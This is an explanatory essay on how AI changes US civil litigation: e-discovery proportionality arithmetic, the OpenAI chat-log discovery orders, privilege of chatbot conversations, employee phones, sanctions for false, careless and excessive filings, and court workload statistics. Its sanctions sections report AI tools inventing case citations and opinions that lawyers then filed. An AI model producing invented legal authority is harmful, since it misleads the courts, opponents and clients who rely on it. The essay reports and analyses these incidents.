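Suppose each custodian holds 100,000 documents. Reviewing them costs $100,000 at $1 a document and $10,000 at 10 cents. A judge who follows the last factor strictly will keep adding custodians until the next one's files would cost more to review than they are worth.

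If the first custodian's files are worth $160,000 to the case and each further custodian's are worth half as much as the last, the first five are worth $160,000, $80,000, $40,000, $20,000 and $10,000. At the old price of $100,000 per custodian, only the first is worth searching. At the new price of $10,000, the judge orders searches of all five, so the requester gets four more custodians' files and the company's bill falls from $100,000 to $50,000.

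Now suppose the value falls more slowly, so that the *k*-th custodian's files are worth $160,000 divided by the square root of *k*. The second custodian's files are worth about $113,000 and the third's about $92,000, so at the old price of $100,000 per custodian the judge orders two, for $200,000. At the new price of $10,000, the judge orders 256, because the 256th custodian's files are worth exactly $10,000. The total bill rises to $2.56 million.

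If the value of the *k*th custodian's files is inversely proportional to *k*, so that the tenth custodian's files are worth a tenth of the first's, the bill stays at $160,000 whatever the price of review, apart from rounding. If value falls faster than that, cheaper review lowers the producing party's bill, and if it falls more slowly, cheaper review raises it.

Searching the 256 custodians' files for $2.56 million is not wasteful under the proportionality test, because the files are worth about $4.9 million to the case. But the company bears the cost and would pay something to avoid it. If the two sides split the gains from settling equally, the extra $2.36 million in search costs adds $1.18 million to the settlement, regardless of what the files contain. A judge can therefore apply proportionality correctly and still increase the pressure to settle that the rule was meant to relieve.

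Review is also only part of the cost. In the large productions that RAND studied, collecting and processing the data took about 27 cents of every dollar. If those steps add 37 cents to each $1 review and AI doesn't reduce that amount, the cost per custodian falls from $137,000 to $47,000. In the slowly falling case, the search then grows from one custodian to 11, instead of from two to 256, and the bill rises from $137,000 to $517,000. In the halving case, the search grows from one custodian to two, and the bill falls to $94,000.

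### Which case is nearer the truth

Nobody has measured how quickly the value of searching further custodians falls, so the evidence is indirect. For ordinary lawsuits it favours the halving case. Usually only a handful of people were involved in a dismissal, and the evidence in a $200,000 claim cannot be worth $4.9 million. The square-root pattern can hold only over a limited range, in cases with very high stakes. According to survey figures that Engstrom and Gelbach cite, discovery in the median federal case cost the parties only 1.5 to 3.5 percent of the stakes, so in most cases cost probably did not keep requests narrow.

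Itami (2025), in *AI Will Soon Transform The E-Discovery Industrial Complex*, reports an industry "armchair consensus" that parties produce less than 5 percent of the data they collect, and that perhaps 5 percent of what they produce is generally relevant to the case. On those figures, a custodian with 100,000 documents would yield fewer than 5,000 for the other side, of which perhaps 250 would be relevant. The figures are rough, but they suggest that a small share of documents holds most of the value. They don't show whether those documents are concentrated among a few custodians or spread evenly across all of them.

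Engstrom and Gelbach predicted in 2020 that review costs would fall faster than document volumes grew, and that disputes over proportionality would largely fade. They reasoned partly that people can write only so much, citing a forecast that a business user's daily emails would rise only from 122 to 126 between 2015 and 2019. Their main reservation was that total costs might stay the same if judges approved ever broader requests. Curl and colleagues take that reservation more seriously, because digitisation also made each document easier to search, yet litigation stayed expensive. They concede that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation was the cause.

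Recent rulings do not show judges abandoning the proportionality limit. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the magistrate judge refused to make the company run its AI on every custodian's complete files, partly because of the cost of processing and hosting them. Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* concludes that generative AI does not eliminate proportionality concerns. JD Supra's *AI Copyright Cases Spotlight Key Discovery Practice Issues* reports that courts are increasingly willing to restrict requests, even where volumes are large. Some courts also set a default number of custodians per side, which applies regardless of what searching costs unless someone persuades the judge to change it.

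The square-root case is therefore a risk mainly in very large disputes, where enough is at stake to justify searching the files of hundreds of custodians. Itami, who directs AI and e-discovery work at the law firm Covington & Burling, expects a larger change, in which parties agree on a written scope and company systems deliver the documents with little lawyer review. He thinks this will "upset the current balance of proportionality".

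### Records that AI creates

The 2020 argument that human attention limits the volume of evidence has weakened since machines began to write much of it. An hour-long meeting used to leave a calendar entry and somebody's notes. With transcription software, it leaves a transcript of about 9,000 words and often a summary. A letter that used to exist in three drafts may now exist in thirty, together with the prompts that produced them. Rule 34 covers data in any medium, so parties can request all of this if it is relevant and proportional. Itami expects generative AI to worsen the problem at first by adding more data, new kinds of data and a wider range of programs that store it.

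Some of these records are unusually revealing. If the sales manager's supervisor asked a chatbot how to justify firing someone who had just complained, that question might be the best evidence in the case. Because people type such questions, a judge has reason to value even minor custodians' chat logs highly.

Individual plaintiffs used to have little for a company to search beyond a diary and a few dozen emails. If a plaintiff has spent a year discussing her job, health and grievances with a chatbot, the company can request the relevant conversations and compare them with her testimony. The company can then answer her broad request with one of its own, and the search will be more intrusive for her than for the company.

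### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The largest test so far is the copyright litigation against OpenAI in the federal court in Manhattan, which combines suits by The New York Times, other news organisations and authors. The news plaintiffs say ChatGPT reproduces their articles. To prove it, they want its conversations with users, most of whom have no connection with the case.

The dispute began over preservation, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Three days later she refused to reconsider the order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025). The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs.

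In its objection to her later orders, OpenAI (2025) describes the bargaining that followed. OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and said it could not search them without decompressing them first, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample. The news plaintiffs proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI began decompressing the sample and removing identifying details in August 2025, and in October the plaintiffs asked for the entire sample.

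OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations linked to the plaintiffs' work by search terms or matching strings of words. It relied on the plaintiffs' estimate that these made up between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. For the rest, it offered statistics about the kinds of use. On November 7, Wang (2025) ordered it to produce the whole de-identified sample.

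When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she held that all 20 million conversations were relevant. Those that reproduced articles were relevant to the plaintiffs' claims, and the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. She also found that producing them would impose only a minimal burden.

On that reasoning the whole sample is relevant, and only proportionality can limit what OpenAI must hand over. But OpenAI had already started to process the entire sample, so handing over all of it would cost little more than handing over part, and sorting it would be extra work. A judge who considers only money therefore has no reason to order sorting. OpenAI's stronger objection was that removing names does not make a conversation about somebody's finances or immigration status any less private. It also complained that the court had protected the Times's own chat logs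 from disclosure while exposing those of people who were not involved in the case.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the material. Stein found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Under that deferential standard, he did not have to decide whether he would have ordered the same.

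Falling review costs made the full sample of 20 million conversations more valuable to the plaintiffs as well as cheaper for OpenAI to produce. A person reading 50 conversations an hour would need 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work, to read them all, so without software the sample would have been nearly useless to the plaintiffs. A language model could read them for about $340,000, at 1.7 cents each.

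The value of a larger sample depends on its purpose. If the plaintiffs want to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, 200 examples give a margin of error of about 14 percent either way. The original 1.4 billion logs would have contained about 14,000 examples, for a margin of under 2 percent, so seventy times the data would have made the estimate about eight times as precise. If the plaintiffs instead want to find every instance of copying, the last million logs are as useful as the first.

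On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That brought the total to 108 million, more than five times what OpenAI had offered as a compromise.

The plaintiffs now also dispute what OpenAI said about its burden. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that they asked for sanctions in July 2026. They accuse the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that OpenAI already held about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the Times sued, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the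 Ukrainian site InternetUA. If these accusations are true, OpenAI overstated the burden that led to the smaller sample, and a judge had no easy way to discover this.

The case is unusual because the logs are the defendant's product. Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) still describes it as relevant to any organisation that uses AI internally, since courts are beginning to decide when parties must produce AI-generated records. An ordinary employer would face a request for a few managers' chats, and Wang's reasoning would not make all of those chats relevant.

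### Whether conversations with AI are privileged

A person who asks a chatbot for legal advice may not get the privacy they would expect with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud prosecution, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same Manhattan court held in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about his defence. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and its provider's terms did not keep the conversations confidential. The conversations were not work product because the defendant's lawyers had not told him to create them.

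Civil litigants without lawyers have done better. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. He treated the program as a tool, so using it did not count as disclosing her thinking to an adversary. The Colorado order in *Morgan v. V2X* later took a similar view. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the civil work-product rule protects material prepared for litigation by a party as well as by a lawyer.

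Neither line of reasoning covers ordinary business use. A manager who consults a chatbot about a difficult employee, without a lawyer and before anyone expects a lawsuit, has little basis for claiming protection. The company has a much better basis if its lawyer puts the same question to a confidential system.

### Privilege logs and clawback orders

More custodians also mean more privileged documents to withhold and describe. If a company produces 5,000 documents for each custodian, which is Itami's figure, and withholds another 250 as privileged, logging the withheld documents at five minutes each takes about 21 hours. A lawyer charging $200 an hour would add about $4,200 to the cost of a $10,000 AI review. For 256 custodians, the log would have 64,000 entries.

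The December 2025 amendments address this only through planning, by making the parties discuss privilege claims at the outset. The parties must put the arrangement in their discovery plan under Rule 26(f), and Rule 16(b) allows the judge to include it in the scheduling order. The rulemakers did not choose between itemised lists, which plaintiffs' lawyers generally prefer, and descriptions by category, which large companies wanted. Parties can now agree early to leave out whole groups of documents, such as emails with trial counsel after the suit began. If a plaintiff's opponent insists on vague categories, the amendments help the plaintiff only by bringing the disagreement to a judge sooner.

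Normally, a party that accidentally produces a privileged document keeps the privilege only if it took reasonable steps to prevent the error and acted promptly to correct it. If the party relied on AI to sort its documents, the two sides may argue over whether that was reasonable. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a federal court can order that disclosure in the case does not waive the privilege, and the order also binds other federal and state courts. An agreement between the parties alone would not bind outsiders. A 502(d) order lets a company rely more heavily on AI to sort privileged documents, because its other opponents can no longer use an error to claim that the privilege was waived.

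Clawback cannot make the other side's lawyers forget what they have read. It could also weaken a party's objection that review is too burdensome, since a judge might reason that a protected party can safely produce documents without checking them. In *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2017), the Court of Federal Claims ordered the government to let its opponents look at documents it had withheld, under a clawback order. In the *Winfield* case in New York, a magistrate judge declined to impose such an arrangement on an unwilling party. The *Winfield* approach seems sounder, because the privilege exists to keep legal advice from the opponent, and a promise not to use the advice in court only partly serves that purpose.

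### Personal phones and the meaning of "control"

Cheap review makes more sources worth searching, but a party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". The Federal Rules have never defined that phrase. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, argues in *Who Has "Possession, Custody, or Control" of the Employee's Personal Mobile Device?* (2026) that rulemakers should now settle its meaning. Rodriguez starts from the fact that employees do much of their work on their own phones.

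Some courts ask whether the employer has a legal right to obtain the messages, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to get them. Rodriguez thinks the legal-right test is too narrow, because a company can move sensitive conversations onto private phones and then disclaim them. He thinks the practical-ability test is too loose, because employees may refuse, or may agree only because they fear for their jobs.

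He proposes a presumption based on agency law, which treats a company as acting through its agents. Courts would presume that a company controls work-related data on the phones of its officers, directors and managers, identified by what they actually do rather than by job title. The requester would have to subpoena other employees individually under Rule 45. In the sales manager's case, the company would have to preserve and search the texts of her supervisor and the two executives. To get a text between two colleagues about her dismissal, her lawyer would have to subpoena one of them.

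The Sedona Conference, a legal research organisation that publishes influential guidance on electronic discovery, prefers the legal-right test. It argues that contracts and established law give both sides a predictable answer, while the practical-ability test produces inconsistent results and can push a company into threatening its staff or breaking foreign privacy law. Rodriguez shares much of this criticism and disagrees with Sedona mainly about evasion. His argument about evasion is the stronger one where senior staff are concerned. In *FTC v. Noland*, people who learned of a government subpoena moved to the encrypted app Signal, and messages disappeared.

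Plaintiffs object that individual subpoenas cost money, and that in wage or harassment cases the important messages may be on the phones of ordinary workers. Rodriguez concedes that this could price out people with small claims, and suggests that judges use targeted subpoenas, staged discovery and fee-shifting to prevent it. Those remedies depend on judges' attention, and small cases get the least of it. He also admits that the line between managers and other employees is blurry, since a first-line supervisor would count as a manager while a powerful lead engineer might not.

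His proposal leaves open whether a company must retrieve data that an outside software provider holds for it. Many conversations with AI are stored on a provider's servers, sometimes in an employee's personal account. A rule about phones would cover the supervisor's texts to her colleagues but would not clearly cover the question she typed into a chatbot the night before the dismissal.

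## Sanctions for false, careless and excessive papers

A judge who finds a request disproportionate will usually narrow or refuse it, and the lawyer who sent it loses little except the time spent writing it. To deter lawyers from sending such requests again, a court needs to impose a sanction, a penalty for breaking the rules of litigation.

AI drafting makes three kinds of bad paper easier to produce. Suppose the company moves for summary judgment and the sales manager's lawyer files a brief opposing it. The brief is false if it relies on a court decision that never happened. It is careless if the lawyer signed it without checking it, even if every citation turns out to be right. It is excessive if the lawyer checked everything but made forty arguments where three would do, so that the company has to answer all forty. Judges now regularly punish false briefs. They seldom punish a careless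 but accurate brief, or an excessive one.

### The rules and the people they bind

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that a party files with the court. Whoever signs one certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that the facts have support, that the legal arguments are not frivolous, and that the purpose is not to harass, delay or needlessly raise costs. A signer who makes no inquiry breaks the rule even if the paper turns out to be sound. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld sanctions on this ground against lawyers who had copied another firm's complaint without investigating.

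An opponent who wants a Rule 11 penalty must first send the signer the motion and wait 21 days. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. Lawyers call this the safe harbour. A judge who acts without a motion does not have to wait, but must first order the signer to explain the conduct. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter repetition, and a fine normally goes to the court.

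Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, where Rule 26(g) covers requests, responses and objections. The signer certifies that the paper is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome, given the needs of the case and the amount at stake. Rule 26(g) has no safe harbour, and the judge must sanction any violation that lacks substantial justification.

Rule 37 sets the penalties for most other discovery failures, including a breach of Rule 34's requirement that productions be organised. A judge can order a company to organise a jumbled production. If the company disobeys, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved, exclude its evidence or enter judgment against it. But Rule 37 deals mainly with parties that hand over too little, so it offers little help against a production that is organised but far too large.

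A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, applies to a lawyer's conduct over the whole case. A lawyer who multiplies the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" may have to pay personally the extra costs and fees this caused. Courts also have an inherent power to punish bad faith. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an award of nearly $1 million against a party under this power. In *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), it limited fee awards under the same power to the costs that the misconduct caused.

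| Power | What it covers | Wrong it fits best | Does it reach self-represented litigants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Court filings outside discovery | False and careless papers | Yes |
| Rule 26(g) | Discovery requests, responses and objections | Careless and excessive papers | Yes |
| Rules 34 and 37 | Productions and disobedience of discovery orders | Disordered or incomplete productions | Yes |
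| Section 1927 | A lawyer's conduct of the case | Excessive papers | Not in most courts |
| Inherent power | Bad faith of any kind | Deliberate falsehood or harassment | Yes |

Section 1927 applies to an "attorney or other person admitted to conduct cases". The federal appeals court in New York held in 1992 that this excludes people who represent themselves, although the federal appeals court in California had upheld a Section 1927 sanction against a self-represented litigant in 1990. Even when a rule covers self-represented litigants, judges expect less legal research from them than from lawyers. These litigants also have no law licence to lose and may have no money to pay a fine. Some courts bar persistent filers from filing without permission or without a lawyer.

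### Invented cases

The cases on AI and sanctions began with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in federal court in Manhattan, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. When the airline moved to dismiss, one of his lawyers researched the answer with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers could not find several of them. Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers filed apparent extracts from the opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

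Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his reason, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Bryton and Cardin (2026) note in *Litigating in the Age of AI* that he saw "nothing inherently improper" in using AI, so long as the lawyer checks the result. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled him. He also pointed out that an invented case wastes the other side's money and the court's time, since somebody has to search for it.

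Since 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material that AI had made up. It had 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted the entries in the database's own file on October 12 and found that, of 1,492 US cases, 885 (59 percent) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. It counted 4 lawyer cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

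Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 lawyer cases, or 27 percent, with a median of $3,000. Those figures include both fines and awards of the opponent's fees. Self-represented litigants pay much less often. In 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 in the United States who had received monetary sanctions since late 2023. Compared with 885 cases, that is about 3 percent, although the two counts cover different dates.

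A federal court in Oregon imposed the largest amount in a US lawyer case, $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, through orders of December 2025 and March 2026. The lawyers had deleted the invented cases from their papers but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a penalty and in October 2026 ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Bloomberg Law reports a December ruling for more than $66,000 in a case against a self-represented litigant.

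The fine is often the smaller part of the penalty. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco disqualified three lawyers from a case in Alabama. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) quotes her as saying the lapse showed "the need for more than a fine and reprimand". In June 2026 the federal appeals court in California fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Judges have also stopped accepting ignorance as an excuse. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeals court wrote that "it defies belief" for a practising lawyer not to know about the problem by now.

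### Four lawyers removed from one case

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* shows how judges treat a lawyer who signs a paper but did not use the AI. Tom Withers says the Mississippi city underpaid him for legal work. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI and a local lawyer who did not. One side's papers contained four invented cases and the other's contained two, according to Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time* (2026).

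On June 8, 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock held that all four lawyers had broken Rule 11 because none of them had checked the citations. The city's out-of-state lawyer had known that her research software did not cover Mississippi, which Aycock called bad faith. She described the local lawyer for Withers as "negligent and careless but not purposeful" (Mississippi Free Press, 2026). Aycock wrote that the duty to verify "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel" (Legal Cheek, 2026).

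The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and referred them to their bar associations. She fined the two who had used AI $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in her district for two years. Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports total fines of $8,000, which leaves a combined $2,000 for the two local lawyers.

The clients had done nothing wrong, yet they lost their lawyers and a March trial date. In an adversarial system, a court relies on each side to expose the other's mistakes, and lawyers who have not read the cases they cite are unlikely to read the ones their opponent cites. Aycock raised the problem of the six invented cases in December 2025, held a hearing in January and ruled in June, so the matter took half a year to resolve.

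### Whether penalties deter

Suppose checking a brief takes ten hours at $300 an hour, so a lawyer who skips the check saves $3,000. If skipping leads to a $5,000 penalty one time in five, the average penalty is $1,000, and the lawyer comes out $2,000 ahead. To remove that gain, a court would have to raise the penalty to $15,000 or the chance of a penalty to three in five.

If AI looks up each citation, reports what the case decided, and leaves the lawyer to read only the doubtful ones, checking might cost $200. With the average penalty still at $1,000, checking would save $800. It would still save money if the odds of a penalty fell to one in twenty. Cutting the cost of checking fifteenfold therefore gives lawyers more reason to check than any increase in fines that judges have seriously tried. Cheaper checking also helps the other side, which raises the odds of getting caught. Free Law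 Project, a nonprofit organisation, already offers free tools that check citations against court records, as Hicks describes.

The example leaves out consequences that may matter more than the fine. If a penalised lawyer also loses $10,000 of work, the average cost of skipping the check rises to $3,000, which is what the old check cost. A referral to the bar can threaten a career. These consequences fall hardest on small practices. A Stanford CIS study of 114 US cases involving lawyers found that half the firms at fault were solo practices and another 39.5 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. However, a lawyer who works alone has nobody else to read the brief.

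Better AI reduces both the number of false briefs that reach the court and lawyers' incentive to check for them. The one-in-five chance of a penalty could, for example, combine an even chance that the draft contains an invented case, an 80 percent chance that somebody notices, and an even chance that the judge then imposes a payment. If a better model cuts the chance of an invented case from 50 to 5 percent, the chance of a penalty falls to one in fifty and the average penalty to $100. A lawyer then saves money on average by skipping even the $200 check.

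Real penalties are also weaker than the example assumes. Replacing the even chance and the $5,000 with Vaquill's figures (27 percent of recorded lawyer cases and a median of $3,000) brings the average penalty in the original example to about $320. Judges also go easier on lawyers who confess. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency gives lawyers a good reason to be honest once they are caught, but it also gives them less reason to check their work in the first place.

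Some lawyers have quickly repeated the offence. Withers's out-of-state lawyer apologised to Aycock in January and, two months later, before Aycock had punished her, filed more invented citations in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to do it again and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". These lawyers may be unusual, but penalties can't deter people who don't consider them before filing.

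The broader record is hard to interpret. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers. Recorded cases instead rose sharply through 2025, while many more lawyers and litigants started using AI. Robert reports that the count then fell in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by November 23.

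Part of the latest drop will disappear as more decisions from that period are added to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The fall of about 19 percent from the first quarter to the third looks more reliable. Charlotin credits it mainly to better AI models and tools, and the timing fits his explanation. Courts rule months after the filing (the invented cases in *Withers* date from 2025 and the decision from June 2026), so the heavy penalties of mid-2026 cannot have caused a decline that began in the spring. The penalties of 2025 could have contributed.

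The number of cases in a database of decisions also depends on how often false papers are detected and written about. The count can rise while false papers become less common if judges and opponents check more carefully, and it can fall while they remain just as common if judges grow tired of writing about invented cases and ignore them. Law360 Canada, reporting a similar count of Canadian decisions, calls its figures a floor because undetected fake citations cannot be counted. A better test of deterrence would compare lawyers with self-represented litigants over time. Lawyers face larger penalties and can lose their licences, so if sanctions work, their share of the cases should be falling. If cases fall at similar rates in both groups, better software is the more likely cause.

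Errors are also becoming harder to see. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left in the false account of what the cases held. The court still sanctioned him under its own Rule 11. A tool that only confirms that a case exists would have missed the error, and an opponent would have had to read the cases to find it.

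### Why excess is harder to punish

A court can easily prove that a cited case is invented by checking whether the decision exists, but it has no comparable test for whether a brief is too long. In a Florida divorce case in the autumn of 2026, the court tried to punish length anyway.

In September, three judges of the state's Fourth District Court of Appeal refused a family lawyer's request to remove the trial judge from her case. They complained of "frivolous, scattershot arguments" and AI slop, and warned that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). The lawyer told a reporter that she does not use AI to generate court filings. Her office pointed out that the judges had not accused her of inventing cases and had imposed no sanction.

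The judges gave her ten days to explain why they should not sanction her, and told her to write the explanation without AI. She filed another 82 pages for them to read. *Domstol sågade advokatens "AI-skräp"* (Colliander, 2026) reports that they referred her to the Florida Bar in October. The dispute had begun over the length of her filings, but by then the judges had more definite complaints, largely about accuracy. She had accused the trial judge of mocking her by mispronouncing her name. Her evidence was misspellings in an unofficial transcript, which had also misspelled the names of nine other people, 61 times in all. She also admitted to a long misquotation in a paper she had filed in the lower court.

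Florida's new general rule also deals only with accuracy. According to LaGrone (2026), *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, the court adopted a requirement in June 2026 that lawyers and self-represented litigants certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A lawyer could truthfully sign that certificate on each of a hundred unnecessary motions.

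A party can flood its opponent with papers that are each proper. Suppose the company in the sales manager's case files 30 motions in a year, each with some basis in law and each costing her lawyer $3,000 to answer. Rule 11 requires her to challenge them one at a time, and a motion with a respectable argument behind it is not frivolous. She could argue that the company's purpose is to raise her costs, but she would have to prove it. The 21-day safe harbour also favours the company. Many federal districts give a party only 14 days to answer a motion, so her lawyer would have to answer before the safe harbour ended, and the company could then withdraw the motion without penalty.

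There is a good case that judges already have the tools to punish excess and don't use them. The rulemakers wrote Rule 26(g) in 1983 to deter excessive discovery as well as evasion. Paul Grimm, then a magistrate judge in Maryland, complained in *Mancia v. Mayflower Textile Services* (2008) that it was among the most important discovery rules and among the least followed. Lawyers still seem to neglect it. Bryton and Cardin, who represent employers, warn that AI lets a party easily write hundreds of document requests. They recommend an agreed limit on the number of requests, specific objections and an early conference with the judge, but they discuss sanctions only in connection with doubtful citations.

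This argument is persuasive for discovery between lawyers. If the sales manager's lawyer sends 400 requests in a $200,000 case, a judge can find the total unreasonable without guessing why they were sent, which avoids much of Easterbrook's objection that courts cannot detect impositional discovery. Section 1927 suits the company's 30 motions better than Rule 11 because it lets the judge consider them together. If the judge finds ten excessive, the company's lawyers owe the sales manager the $30,000 it cost to answer them.

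Both tools have gaps that AI is likely to widen. Rule 26(g) depends on burden, so cheaper review weakens it as it weakens a proportionality objection, even if answering 400 requests still takes substantial work. In most courts, Section 1927 doesn't cover self-represented litigants, who account for the majority of the US cases in Charlotin's database. Many judges also require proof of bad faith or recklessness before they apply it, so a lawyer whose software drafts too much would probably avoid sanctions under it if they honestly thought every page might help the client.

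Harsher use of sanctions could also add to the volume. Between 1983 and 1993, Rule 11 required judges to punish every violation and had no safe harbour. Lawyers filed so many motions for sanctions that the rulemakers made the penalties optional and added the 21-day safe harbour. With AI, a lawyer could write a motion accusing the other side of excess as easily as the other side wrote its papers, and the accused lawyer would have to answer it. The judge would then have to read the arguments from both sides, and read all 30 of the company's motions closely enough to decide which ten were unnecessary.

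## What AI-drafted filings have done to court workload

Charlotin's database counts only faulty filings that a judge wrote about. To find out how much more judges have to read, researchers need to count everything that parties file. They can do this for the US federal courts, which record every case and every docket entry, such as a motion, response, order or notice of hearing.

The largest count so far is by Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They combined records of more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005 with 46 million docket entries, and had complete entries for 54 of the 94 federal district courts. They left out prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and organised mass litigation, because one mass litigation had added 196,000 self-represented cases in northern Florida in a single year.

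### More people are suing without a lawyer

For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of these cases involved somebody without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year through 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. That increase accounts for 59 percent of the growth in all civil filings over the earlier average.

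Almost all of the new cases come from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacks a lawyer nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacks one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. A defendant has to respond to a lawsuit, but a plaintiff can decide that suing is too difficult, so a tool that makes complaints easier to write should mostly add plaintiffs without lawyers.

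The growth in self-representation also depends on the kind of case. Shah and Levy ranked 86 categories of lawsuit by how often people represented themselves in the years before AI, and split them into a "simple" and a "complex" half. The simple half included civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the complex half included patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple half and barely moved in the complex one. The labels describe past rates of self-representation rather than difficulty, but they do track how formulaic the paperwork is. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for categories that contain 63 percent of the simple cases and none of the complex ones.

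Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise across about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff was 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent after it, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. It grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year after it, with no immediate jump, as one would expect if people took up the tools gradually.

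Some of these plaintiffs might otherwise have hired a lawyer, but most were probably new to the courts. Shah and Levy found no fall in cases with lawyers on both sides. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found that such cases grew 21 percent between 2022 and 2025, although they were still 3 percent below their 2019 level. They also found that household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. If many people had stopped using lawyers, at least one of those figures should have fallen.

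### More entries in each case

New cases add less work if judges can dismiss them quickly, so Shah and Levy also counted the docket entries in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more of these early entries per court than before AI, because each court had about 87 percent more of these cases and each case had 38 percent more entries (23.3, up from 16.9). All of the growth in entries per case came from the simple categories.

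| Self-represented cases | Early entries per case, before AI | Early entries per case, mid-2025 | Early entries per court each quarter, before AI | Early entries per court each quarter, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple categories | 16.4 | 24.3 | 802 | 2,234 |
| Complex categories | 19.0 | 19.2 | 227 | 413 |

Early entries rose in cases run by lawyers too, by 23 percent, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Shah and Levy attribute this to lawyers' own use of AI and think it may be the start of an arms race. If the 54 courts are typical of the rest, all federal civil cases together now generate roughly 43 percent more early entries than before. Because there are about five times as many cases with lawyers as without, they account for about two-thirds of that increase, although public discussion has focused on people who sue with a chatbot.

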